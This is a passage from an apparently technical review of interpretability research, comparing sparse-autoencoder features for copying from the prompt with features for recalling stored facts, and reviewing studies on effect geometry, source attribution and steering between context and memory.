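Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel. The inputs that activate this neuron look unrelated, but it is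 clearly value-like because it adds the same name to the output in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall fit the earlier evidence that a fact has no single feature. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

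How few neurons would be needed is disputed. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in selected parts of one large model, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore harder to interpret neuron by neuron, even though they are proportionally sparser.

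To test whether the John neuron's role depends on the source of the name, an experimenter could check whether it also contributes when the prompt says that an invented person's name is John and then asks for the name. If it did, a stored fact and a mapping given in the prompt would share a value-like unit. If it didn't, attention heads might simply have copied the name without using the feed-forward layers, and an analysis of neurons leaves out whatever attention heads write directly.

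## Do the two kinds of feature change the output in different ways?

Hoang and colleagues also compared the features' effects, because two sets with no features in common can still have the same effect. They tested whether removing a feature changes the model's output in the same way on every prompt or differently depending on the prompt.

### From single removals to a cloud of effects

Their method, *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis* (FEGA), examines one feature $j$ at a time.

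1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
2. In each context $c$, remove the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and record the effect on the logits, $\Delta_j^{(c)}$.
3. Divide each effect by its length, $v_c = \Delta_j^{(c)} / \lVert \Delta_j^{(c)} \rVert$, so that only its direction remains.

The *concentration score* is the average similarity between all pairs of directions:

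$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} v_c^{\top} v_{c'} .$$

It equals 1 if every removal changes the logits in the same direction, and it is close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. The toy case below compares a perfect copying feature with a feature for France.

| Prompt | Effect of removing the copying feature | Effect of removing the France feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *apple* falls by 2 | *France* falls by 2 |
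| 2 | *car* falls by 3 | *France* falls by 1 |
| 3 | *river* falls by 1 | *France* falls by 4 |

The France feature scores 1 because its three effects are identical after normalisation, while the copying feature scores 0 because its three effects are at right angles. Yet the copying feature does the same thing on every prompt: it supports the correct answer. On 64 prompts with 64 different answers, its effects would point in 64 unrelated directions. Widely scattered effects therefore don't show that a feature is incoherent.

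A feature with fixed content can also score 0. For example, removing a Paris feature might make *France* less likely when the answer should be a country, *French* when it should be a language and *Europe* when it should be a continent. The feature always represents Paris, but its effects vary as much as those of the copying feature.

The score also doesn't directly measure what happens to the answer, because it covers all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, not just the plausible answers. If removing a feature lowers the logit for *France* by 3 in two contexts and moves every other logit up or down by 0.05, in unrelated patterns, the small changes add up to a squared length of $256{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 640$, compared with 9 for *France*. The similarity between the two effects is then only about $9/649$, or 0.01, even though *France* fell by the same amount both times.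 Conversely, a small rise shared by all logits would push the score toward 1 while barely changing any probability. It is unclear how often real features behave like this.

### The possible shapes

A low score can have several causes, so FEGA tests for other regular shapes too. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of the table of pairwise similarities, which indicate how much of the cloud lies along each of its main dimensions. The share that the first $k$ dimensions explain is

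$$S^{(k)} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n} .$$

Each feature gets the first label in this table whose conditions it meets.

| Label | What removal does | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Changes the logits the same way each time | $C_j \geq 0.80$ |
| Single axis | Changes them along one line, with the sign reversed in some contexts | $S^{(1)} \geq 0.80$, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
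| Several directions | Changes them in one of two to four ways | Average similarity of at least 0.70 within each group |
| Low-dimensional | Changes them in varied ways that fit into a few dimensions | $S^{(k)} \geq 0.90$ for $k$ = 2, 3, 4 or 8, or a similar test on the variation around the average effect |
| Diffuse | Changes them in ways that spread over many dimensions | None of the above, and many dimensions matter |
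| Undefined | Fits no description | None of the above |

Hoang and colleagues don't label features that have fewer than eight usable contexts or whose removal had almost no effect in more than 30% of contexts. They give a separate label to the few nearly one-dimensional clouds that narrowly fail the first two tests, and count them as low-dimensional.

The threshold for a single direction is hard to meet. Suppose removing the France feature lowers *France* by 2 and raises one competitor by 1, which is *Japan* in one context and *Spain* in another. The similarity between the two effects is $4/5 = 0.80$, exactly the threshold. If *France* fell by only 1, the similarity would be 0.50. A feature for France could thus miss the first label simply because removing it raises different countries in different contexts. If removing it only ever raises a few countries, the effects still fit into a few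 dimensions.

### What Hoang and colleagues found

FEGA was applied to the features selected for each task. The pointer-like group comes from the four tasks with examples or rules in the prompt, and the value-like group comes from the task about a city's country. The table gives the percentage of features in each group with each label, leaving out features with too little evidence.

| Label | ReLU: pointer | ReLU: value | TopK: pointer | TopK: value | Matryoshka: pointer | Matryoshka: value |
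|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Axis or several directions | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Low-dimensional | 0.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 36.3 | 1.9 | 30.3 |
| Diffuse | 21.5 | 24.1 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 48.1 | 25.8 |
| Undefined | 77.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 37.8 | 46.3 | 43.4 |
| *Number of features* | 135 | 7,715 | 50 | 1,167 | 54 | 1,750 |

Of the 239 pointer-like selections, 159 are undefined, 74 are diffuse, three are low-dimensional and three have a single direction. These counts can include the same feature more than once, because a feature counts once for each task on which it passes the selection rule. For example, the two Matryoshka selections with a single direction come from the word-content and rule-completion tasks, which share eight features, so both could be the same feature.

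Value-like features are no more likely than pointer-like ones to push the output in a single direction. Only 25 of 10,632 (0.2%) do, compared with three of the pointer-like selections (1.3%). Three cases are too few to establish that pointer-like features do this more often, but the result contradicts the expectation that a feature for a fact pushes the output one way while a feature for an operation doesn't.

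Low-dimensional structure is less common among pointer-like features than among value-like ones. Three of the 239 pointer-like features have this label, but about 53 would if it were as common among them as among value-like features in the same SAEs.

The results suggest that pointer-like features almost never have simple effects, while value-like features sometimes do. Hoang and colleagues' description of pointer-like effects as predominantly diffuse is less certain. It holds for 74 of the 80 selections to which FEGA could assign a shape, but most selections have no defined shape. In the ReLU SAE, the diffuse label is even slightly less common among pointer-like features than among value-like ones.

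The percentages exclude another 8,750 value-like features, 45% of those Hoang and colleagues selected, because there was too little evidence about them. The results therefore describe the value-like features that are active more often.

### Could small samples explain the difference?

A cloud of $n$ effects can't have more than $n$ dimensions, which makes small clouds look simpler than large ones. If a perfect copying feature is tested on eight prompts with eight different answers, eight dimensions explain all of its effects, and it meets every condition for the low-dimensional label. With nine of each, eight dimensions explain only 89% of the effects, and the feature no longer qualifies for the label. With 64 of each, eight dimensions explain 12.5%.

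This matters because the two groups probably differ in sample size. Every pointer-like feature is active on at least 45,000 prompts, so finding 64 contexts for each should be easy. Many value-like features are active on far fewer, and some that qualified must have been close to the minimum of eight contexts. Hoang and colleagues treat labels based on fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory but include them in their totals.

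The problem mainly affects the form of the label given to clouds that fit into three, four or eight dimensions. This form accounts for 1,390 of the 2,032 low-dimensional value-like features and all three of the pointer-like ones. Leaving it out is a crude but useful check. The remaining forms require either the cloud to fit into two dimensions or its variation around the average effect to fit into at most four. Eight unrelated effects would fail both tests. These forms cover 642 value-like features and no pointer-like ones. If pointer-like selections received these labels at the value-like rates, about 18 would have one.

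Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although they may exaggerate it. A better check would be to recalculate the labels of the pointer-like features from random subsets of their contexts, matched in size to the value-like samples.

### When the right answer keeps changing

Hoang and colleagues argue that, as in the toy case, pointer-like features have scattered effects because the word to copy changes from prompt to prompt, which changes the effect on the logits. The translation task offers some support for this. The model gets the German word from its weights, but the right word still changes from prompt to prompt. All 57 translation selections are undefined or diffuse, whereas about 14 would be low-dimensional if they resembled the value-like features in the same SAEs. Translation features therefore behave like copying features even though they help produce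 stored information, which fits the idea that a feature's effects depend on its role rather than on the source of the answer. But Hoang and colleagues selected translation features with the same rule as copying features, so the rule could explain the resemblance.

A more direct test would describe each effect by the role of the words it changes. An experimenter could record the change in logit for the correct answer, for other words in the prompt and for everything else, instead of separate logits for *apple*, *car* and *river*. The perfect copying feature would then have the effect $(-1, 0, 0)$ on every prompt and score 1. A France feature would still score 1 when effects are recorded by word, but could score lower when they are recorded by role, because *France* is the right answer on some prompts and a wrong one on others. This test would distinguish a coherent pointer-like feature from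 an incoherent one, which FEGA can't do.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) provides independent evidence that a feature's effect can vary predictably. It studies features active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and some pairs in the middle layers seem to track whichever ideas a text is currently about. In one text, one member of a layer-12 pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on someone looking for a buyer. In another text, one was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

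To test these pairs, Sun and colleagues strengthened one member while Gemma continued a text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to passages where the first member had been active or to passages where the second had. For the three layer-12 pairs they report, the judge rated 3–5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text and 71–76% unclear when they came from other texts. So strengthening such a feature promotes a particular topic, but which topic depends on the text.

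This is close to what a pointer-like feature should do, and it occurs at the layer that Hoang and colleagues examined. But the figures come from the pairs that responded best to steering, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the features stand for general properties that are hard to put into words.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

The selection rule allows pointer-like features that are active on almost any text. If some are, their effects may vary for reasons unrelated to copying or lookup. Sun and colleagues found that frequently active features have many functions, such as tracking a token's position in the text or adjusting the model's confidence in its prediction.

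A feature that adjusts confidence would look diffuse. Suppose removing it makes the model more confident by multiplying every logit by 1.1. The effect is then 0.1 times the original logits, so its direction depends on what the model was already predicting. On the apple, car and river prompts, removing the feature would mostly change the logits for *apple*, *car* and *river* respectively, much as removing a copying feature does. Sun and colleagues found such confidence effects in layer 25, near the end of the model, so confidence features may be less of a problem at layer 12.

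Hoang and colleagues could use the similarly active comparison features from their accuracy tests as a control. Running FEGA on them would show whether scattered effects are typical of any feature that is active this often. If they are, we can learn little about pointers from the geometry.

### What happens after layer 12

Removing a feature always changes layer 12 along the same line, so any change of direction must come from the later half of the model. Attention is a likely cause. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to work out how each feature would affect the next layer's attention heads. A head compares a *query*, which represents what information is relevant at one position, with a *key* at each earlier position. Some features strongly alter the query at their own position, and others alter the key.

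Liu and Deng then removed features they had picked out using the weights and measured the change in attention. Removing features that alter the query typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features active at the same position. For features that alter the key, the ratio was at least nine. Features in the middle layers had the greatest potential to engage attention.

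This suggests how a copying feature could do the same thing in every prompt but affect the logits of different words. At the last token of the prompt, the feature could help set the query that a later head uses to find the word to copy. Without the feature, the head would attend elsewhere, and the logit of that word would fall. Liu and Deng didn't examine Hoang and colleagues' features, but applying their weight test to the pointer-like sets would show how many of them affect queries.

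Later layers can also compensate when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled an attention layer during factual recall, the effect of another attention layer increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example of how this can happen. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract $0.7x$. Deleting the early component removes both effects, so the logit changes by only $0.3x$.

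Such compensation doesn't necessarily scatter a feature's effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied it in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of that signal from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict. For most components, the contribution followed a straight line:

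$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that the component counteracted the signal, and did so less as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, so the size of the compensation also varies.

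But if later components respond to a feature in fixed proportion, a change in its activity changes only the size of its effect, which FEGA ignores, and not the direction. Suppose removing a feature lowers *France* by 3 and raises *Spain* by 1 on one prompt. On another prompt, where the feature is half as active, removing it lowers *France* by 1.5 and raises *Spain* by 0.5, so the direction is the same. The direction changes only if different later components respond on different prompts, or if the same ones respond in different proportions. Ahmad and colleagues' lines describe averages over many prompts that all ask for the same kind of verdict, so they don't show how much the proportions vary between individual prompts or between tasks.

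Hoang and colleagues suggest applying FEGA at successive layers. If a copying feature's effects were consistent up to a particular attention layer and scattered after it, the prompt's own content would enter at that layer.

### Curved surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts correspond to a curved surface, or *manifold*, whereas the explanations so far treat a feature's direction as meaningful by itself. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for days of the week form a ring, and those for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving a vector gradually from one day's average to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes matter for its output.

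An SAE could represent such a surface in two ways. A small fixed group of features could span the space that contains it, which Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*. Or each feature could cover one region of the surface. In the five types of SAE they trained, they found a messy mixture, with many overlapping features that each covered part of the surface. When the surface represented calendar years, some features were active on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

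On a curved surface, removing one feature can have opposite effects at different points. For example, if days lie on a ring of radius 1 and one feature supplies the horizontal coordinate, removing that feature moves $(0.7, 0.7)$ to $(0, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, -0.7)$ to $(0, -0.7)$. The first result is closest to the day at the top of the ring, and the second to the day at the bottom. Both lie inside the ring, where the model's own vectors wouldn't normally be, so the later layers may respond unpredictably.

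This could help explain why value-like features rarely have a single direction, yet their effects often fit into a few dimensions. If the model arranges countries on a surface by region or language, removing one feature might shift the prediction toward different neighbours in different contexts. The link is still a hypothesis, because Bhalla and colleagues studied the shape of internal vectors, not the effects of removals on logits, and they didn't examine features from the city-and-country task. The explanation seems less relevant to copying random words, which have no natural order, but it might apply to an operation that depends on position, such as choosing the second or third fact in a list.

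### Operations spread over many features

The effect of removing a single feature may also be hard to interpret if the operation depends on many features together. This may be why removing task-related SAE features did little harm to the small arithmetic models in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*. Those features tracked how many numbers the prompt marked for addition and those numbers' positions. According to the paper, the addition itself was spread out in a way that single features didn't capture.

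This is weak evidence about Gemma. Most of the paper's models had no feed-forward layers, and its measure of how few dimensions the computation needs comes from the path of the weights during training, not from the vectors that an SAE decomposes. Hoang and colleagues also found the opposite result in Gemma. Removing nine TopK features destroyed most of the model's ability to do the word-content task, so the features they selected clearly do more than keep track of the task.

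However, they removed those nine features together, while FEGA removes them one at a time. If the nine work together, removing one might have only a small, irregular effect because the rest still carry out the operation. Applying FEGA to the whole set would test this. If the explanation is right, removing all nine should have more consistent effects across prompts with the same correct label than removing any one alone.

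### Input features and output features

Other researchers divide features by whether they reflect the text that the model has just processed or influence what it writes next. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, first converted each feature's direction into word scores and listed the top 20 tokens. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they strengthened the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the listed tokens became more likely. They used the listed token with the best rank $r$ and its probability $p$, in a vocabulary $V$:

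$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A layer-8 feature in Gemma-2 active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write about hair.

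This distinction divides value-like features, which have fixed content, into those that register a concept and those that promote a word. It doesn't separate value-like features from pointer-like ones. Only features that promote a word should be expected to change the output in a single direction. The effect of a feature that registers "Paris" depends on how later layers use it, which varies with the question. A pure copying feature would probably score low on both measures, because no fixed list of words describes what activates it or what it promotes.

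Layer depth could therefore explain much of what Hoang and colleagues found. In Gemma-2-2B, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third, with low scores for both in between. Layer 12 is about halfway through, before most of the features that promote particular words. Liu and Deng's weight analysis is consistent with this. By their criteria, an average of 24% of Gemma-2-2B's features promote a coherent group of words, and the share is lowest in the middle layers. That percentage depends on their thresholds, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they varied them.

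Neither study measured whether a feature's effect is consistent. Arad and colleagues calculated the output score from one prompt, and Liu and Deng checked each feature's effect on the text that activated it most. The *Jacobian lens*, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), uses about a thousand prompts but averages a direction's effect over them. For a feature that copies a different word each time, the average of a thousand equally strong effects would be about 3% as long as each one, so the feature would seem to have almost no effect. FEGA compares the individual effects before any averaging, so it can distinguish such a feature from one that has no effect.

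## What would a split change in explaining and steering a model's answers?

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "The capital of France is Berlin. The capital of France is", and the model answers *Berlin*. The researcher wants to know where the answer came from and how to change it. How much SAE features would help depends on how far stored facts and mappings given in the prompt use separate features. The table shows what would follow in three possible cases. These outcomes are inferred, and no experiment has produced them.

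| | Clean split | Partial split | No split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features do the two abilities share? | None | Features for contents, such as Berlin, but not features for copying | All of them |
| Where did *Berlin* come from? | The features behind the answer identify the source | Copying features point to the prompt, but the Berlin features fit either source | The features fit either source |
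| What would removing the Paris features used in recall do? | The model couldn't recall Paris but could still copy "Paris" from a prompt | It would have trouble with *Paris* from either source but could still copy other words | It would have trouble with both, and no other removal could separate them |
| Would a label based on the most strongly activating texts describe the features behind the copying? | Only if it described a relation between words, such as repetition | The same for general copying features, while "Berlin" would suit the Berlin features | "Berlin" might fit, but it wouldn't reveal the source |

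A clean split would require the model to use one set of features for Berlin on this prompt and another on "The capital of Germany is", where the word comes from the weights.

Even then, removing features could mislead the interpreter. Paraselli and colleagues found that attention to a false statement suppresses what the feed-forward layers contribute from memory, so the Paris features may be barely active on this prompt. Removing them would then change nothing, and the interpreter might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't store the fact. Watching where the model attends could also mislead, because Paraselli and colleagues saw signs that late-layer attention to the supplied text occasionally supports the stored answer.

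A general copying feature can be hard to label because the texts that most strongly activate it may have no word or topic in common. If the interpreter sees only short excerpts, they may leave out the earlier occurrence of the copied word that explains the activation. A good label is still possible because it can describe a pattern instead of a topic. Hoang and colleagues point to a feature in Gemma-2-9B that is active on every token after a punctuation mark. But such a label describes only when a feature is active, so it wouldn't show that removing the copying feature makes *Berlin* less likely on one prompt and *apple* less likely on another.

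### Detecting the source of an answer

If the first sentence of the prompt said Paris instead of Berlin, the prompt and the model's stored facts would support the same answer, and we couldn't tell from the output which one the model used. This matters for systems that retrieve a document and have a model answer from it, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the document.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer came from the prompt or from stored knowledge. To get examples with a known source, they used Wikipedia passages to build prompts that left the model only one source to use.

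1. Pick a name in the passage and test whether the model can supply it without the passage.
2. If it can, delete the name, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If it can't, leave the name in, so that the model has to read it.
4. End the prompt with a cue for the name, and record the model's vectors as it answers.

The classifier takes a weighted average of the vectors from all layers and turns it into a probability that the answer came from memory:

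$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b) .$$

Brink and colleagues tested the classifier on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It reached a macro-F1 score of 0.91–0.92 on new passages at the first token of the answer, and 0.94–0.96 at the last token of the name. (Macro-F1 weights the two classes equally, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65–0.67, so the wording of the passages contains some information about the source, but much less than the internal state does.

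In the training examples, the model knows every name it recalls and none of the names it reads, so the classifier could be detecting familiarity, much as the known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. It could also be detecting whether the answer appears in the prompt. Further tests help distinguish these two possibilities.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Unknown fact, passage states it | 92–99.6% labelled as read |
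| Question without a passage | 96–99.6% labelled as recalled |
| Known fact, unrelated passage | 92% labelled as recalled |
| Unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | Score of 0.72 |
| Known fact, passage states it | 87.1% labelled as read |
| Prompt contradicts a stored fact | Macro-F1 of 0.77–0.81 |

The 87.1% is evidence against the familiarity shortcut, because the model had stored these facts and the classifier still didn't label them as recalled. It fits the other shortcut well, since the answer was in the prompt. The score of 0.72 suggests that this shortcut explains some, but not all, of the classifier's success. Brink and colleagues conclude that models default to the passage when either source could supply the answer. But nobody has independently established which source the models used on those questions, so the figure may reflect how the classifier assigns labels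 more than how the models choose a source.

The labels are of some use in predicting errors. Errors were up to about 70% more common when a question required memory but the classifier indicated that the model had relied on a misleading passage, and about 30% more common when a question required the passage but the model had apparently relied on memory.

Researchers can label with more certainty whether an answer came from the passage or from memory if they edit the passage. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), one passage places the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so a model that answers *New York* must have read it there. In a second version, a dash replaces "Seattle", so the model has to rely on memory. However, the two passages also differ in content, since one has a plausible city where the other has a dash. The technique also works only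 when researchers control the text.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, approached the case where memory and document agree by testing whether a model processes a document differently if it saw that document in training. They ran nine models with and without each document. For each layer they measured how far the document moved the last token's vector along a chosen direction $v_\ell$:

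$$s_\ell = \big(h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}\big)^\top v_\ell .$$

A classifier that used these measurements and a few based on the output separated the two kinds of document with an AUC of 0.71–0.95. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random document from one group above a random document from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text reached at most 0.60.

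The main difficulty is how "unseen" documents are defined. The "seen" passages come from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. All nine models are years newer than that, so they probably trained on many of the later articles too, and the classifier may be separating older articles from newer ones. Most of the signal remained after the passages were matched by topic, but topic matching doesn't rule out differences of date. On another dataset, MIMIR, the AUC fell to 0.48–0.55, which Yu, Xing and colleagues attribute to differences in where that dataset's texts come from. They also state that their method can't certify the source of any single answer, because a document in the prompt can also have been in the model's training data.

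Accurately detecting whether a model is recalling or reading wouldn't establish that the two use separate features. A classifier needs only one direction along which they differ, and they could differ that way while using exactly the same features at different strengths.

### Choosing the source with SAE features

Steering tests more than detection does because it shows how changing the model's state affects its answer. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpARE, which selects SAE features and uses them to make a model favour either its memory or the prompt.

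1. Ask questions with a passage that contradicts a stored fact, and sort the runs by whether the model gave the passage's answer or the stored one.
2. Encode the vector at the last position of each prompt, and keep the features with the highest *mutual information* with the choice. These are the features whose activations reveal most about which answer the model gives.
3. Put each feature in a prompt group or a memory group, depending on which kind of answer it is more active for.

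To steer toward memory, SpARE weakens the prompt group and strengthens the memory group. Let $c_i$ be the average activation of feature $i$ when the model follows the passage, or zero if the feature isn't in the prompt group. Let $m_i$ be the corresponding value for the memory group. The edit is

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i, 0), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\,(z^+ - z^-) .$$

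For example, if a prompt feature has an activation of 2 and an average of 3, the edit subtracts only 2, to keep the activation from going below zero. If a memory feature has an activation of 1 and an average of 4, the edit adds 3. The number $\alpha$ scales the whole change. SpARE adds this change to the original vector instead of decoding a new one, because the SAE's reconstruction error reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

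The table shows the percentage of NQSwap questions on which the model gave the intended answer. NQSwap is one of two datasets that Zhao and colleagues used.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, memory | Llama-2-7B, memory | Gemma-2-9B, memory | Llama-3-8B, prompt | Llama-2-7B, prompt | Gemma-2-9B, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 22.2 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 |
| Activation addition (a steering vector) | 37.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
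| Worked examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 |

SpARE did best in every column, and in Gemma-2-9B it used fewer than 0.05% of the SAE features in the layers it edited. But its advantage varies. It beat worked examples by only one point when steering Gemma toward memory, and no method got the stored answer more than half the time. On the second dataset, a task vector steered Llama-2-7B toward the prompt almost as well as SpARE (86.9% against 87.3%). The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, a plain instruction to trust one source.

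SpARE's two groups have no features in common, but only because the third step assigns each feature to one group. The second step also excludes shared features. A feature that is equally active for both answers carries no information about the choice, so SpARE leaves it out even if the model needs it for both answers.

One of Zhao and colleagues' ablations fits poorly with a clean split. When they removed the features for the unwanted source without adding any for the other, the model gave neither the stored answer nor the passage's answer on any question. If the features for the prompt served only the prompt, removing them should have left the model able to recall stored answers. Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that SpARE removes the original behaviour. It could also mean that answering from either source depends on some of those features, or that the edit produced a vector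 that later layers couldn't use.

### One vector for copying or recalling

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a steering vector without an SAE. They compared sentences that mention a false answer in passing with sentences that assert it. For a question about Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence calls the Americas a popular source of heirloom seeds, and the other places Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas. Averaging the model's vectors over a dataset of 7,642 examples gave

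$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat a false claim in the prompt as irrelevant and recall the stored fact, while a negative $\alpha$ should make it treat a passing mention as relevant and copy it.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. In Gemma-2-2B, a steering strength of $\alpha = -3$ was enough to induce copying whether they applied it at the false answer, the subject or the last token, and it barely affected fluency. Restoring recall took $\alpha = 30$, worked only at the false answer's token, and sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the output is. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the output became incoherent.

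The results on PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure facts, complicate that conclusion, partly because the paper describes them in two ways. The numbers are percentages.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | T5Gemma-2B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recall after steering, figure caption | 66 | 74 | 25 |
| Recall after steering, main text | 66 | 73 | 25 |
| Best copying after steering, figure caption | 34 | 46 | 15 |
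| Recall *before* steering toward copying, main text | 34 | 54 | 15 |

The first two rows differ only by one point for T5Gemma. (The gap is wider on a second benchmark, where the text gives Gemma's recall as 42% and the caption gives it as 53%.) The last two rows have identical figures for two of the three models but describe opposite behaviours, so one description is probably wrong. If the caption is right, steering got Gemma to recall on 66% of questions and to copy on 34%. Copying would then succeed less often, though it would still be easier in that it needs a smaller push and does less damage.

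The set-up may partly explain the size of the asymmetry. In the system prompt, Farahani and colleagues told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge otherwise, so steering toward recall went against the instruction. They acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They also computed a separate vector for each layer, and in Gemma, recall worked best around layer 6 and copying around layer 12. If the vectors differ in length, strengths of 30 and −3 are not on the same scale.

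When they steered toward recall at the false answer's token, the model attended less to that token and more to the subject of the question, and the stored answer then overtook the false one. Changes in the feed-forward layers were slight. The vector therefore seems to redirect attention and rely on the model's existing mechanisms for recall.

### Why a switch doesn't imply separate features

A steering vector could reliably switch a model between stored facts and the prompt even if one component produces both answers. In the two-layer model that Li and colleagues analysed, for example, the second attention head can either recall a stored fact or copy from the prompt. If copying has a weight of 7.4 before normalisation and recall has 2.7, the head favours copying. A steering vector that raised the head's attention score for the subject from 1 to 3 would increase the weight for recall to 20.1,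 and the same head would then recall.

The shift of attention that Farahani and colleagues observed fits this picture, and so does the earlier work they describe by Minder and others. Minder and others fine-tuned models to choose between context and prior knowledge, then found a single dimension in one layer that acts as a "knob" for the choice. One dimension can't hold the facts or the contents of the prompt, so finding it reveals little about how the model represents either.

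Zhao and colleagues' tests all involve a conflict between the passage and a stored fact. As with pruned heads, a better test of a split would be to suppress the group of features SpARE ties to the prompt and then ask for the capital of France with no passage.

### The same conflict, posed differently

Labelling a feature as "favouring memory" also assumes that conflicts between memory and the prompt have a typical outcome. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagree about whether models rely on memory or the prompt because those studies set up the conflict differently. The paper distinguishes three situations and proposes that a different factor matters most in each.

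- A document appears alone, and its quality matters most.
- The model's own answer and the document compete openly, and it matters most how well the model knows the fact.
- The task specifies which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

The experiments used 450 PopQA questions, each with one false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The table gives the percentage of cases where each model followed the false sentence. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

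| Model | Sentence alone | After the model has answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence 98.2% of the time when a single message told it what it had previously answered and then gave the sentence, but 84.0% of the time when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. In the second version, it followed 94.6% of false sentences about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about well-known ones. Gemini's rate hardly differed between the two, though it readily disregarded the document when told to.

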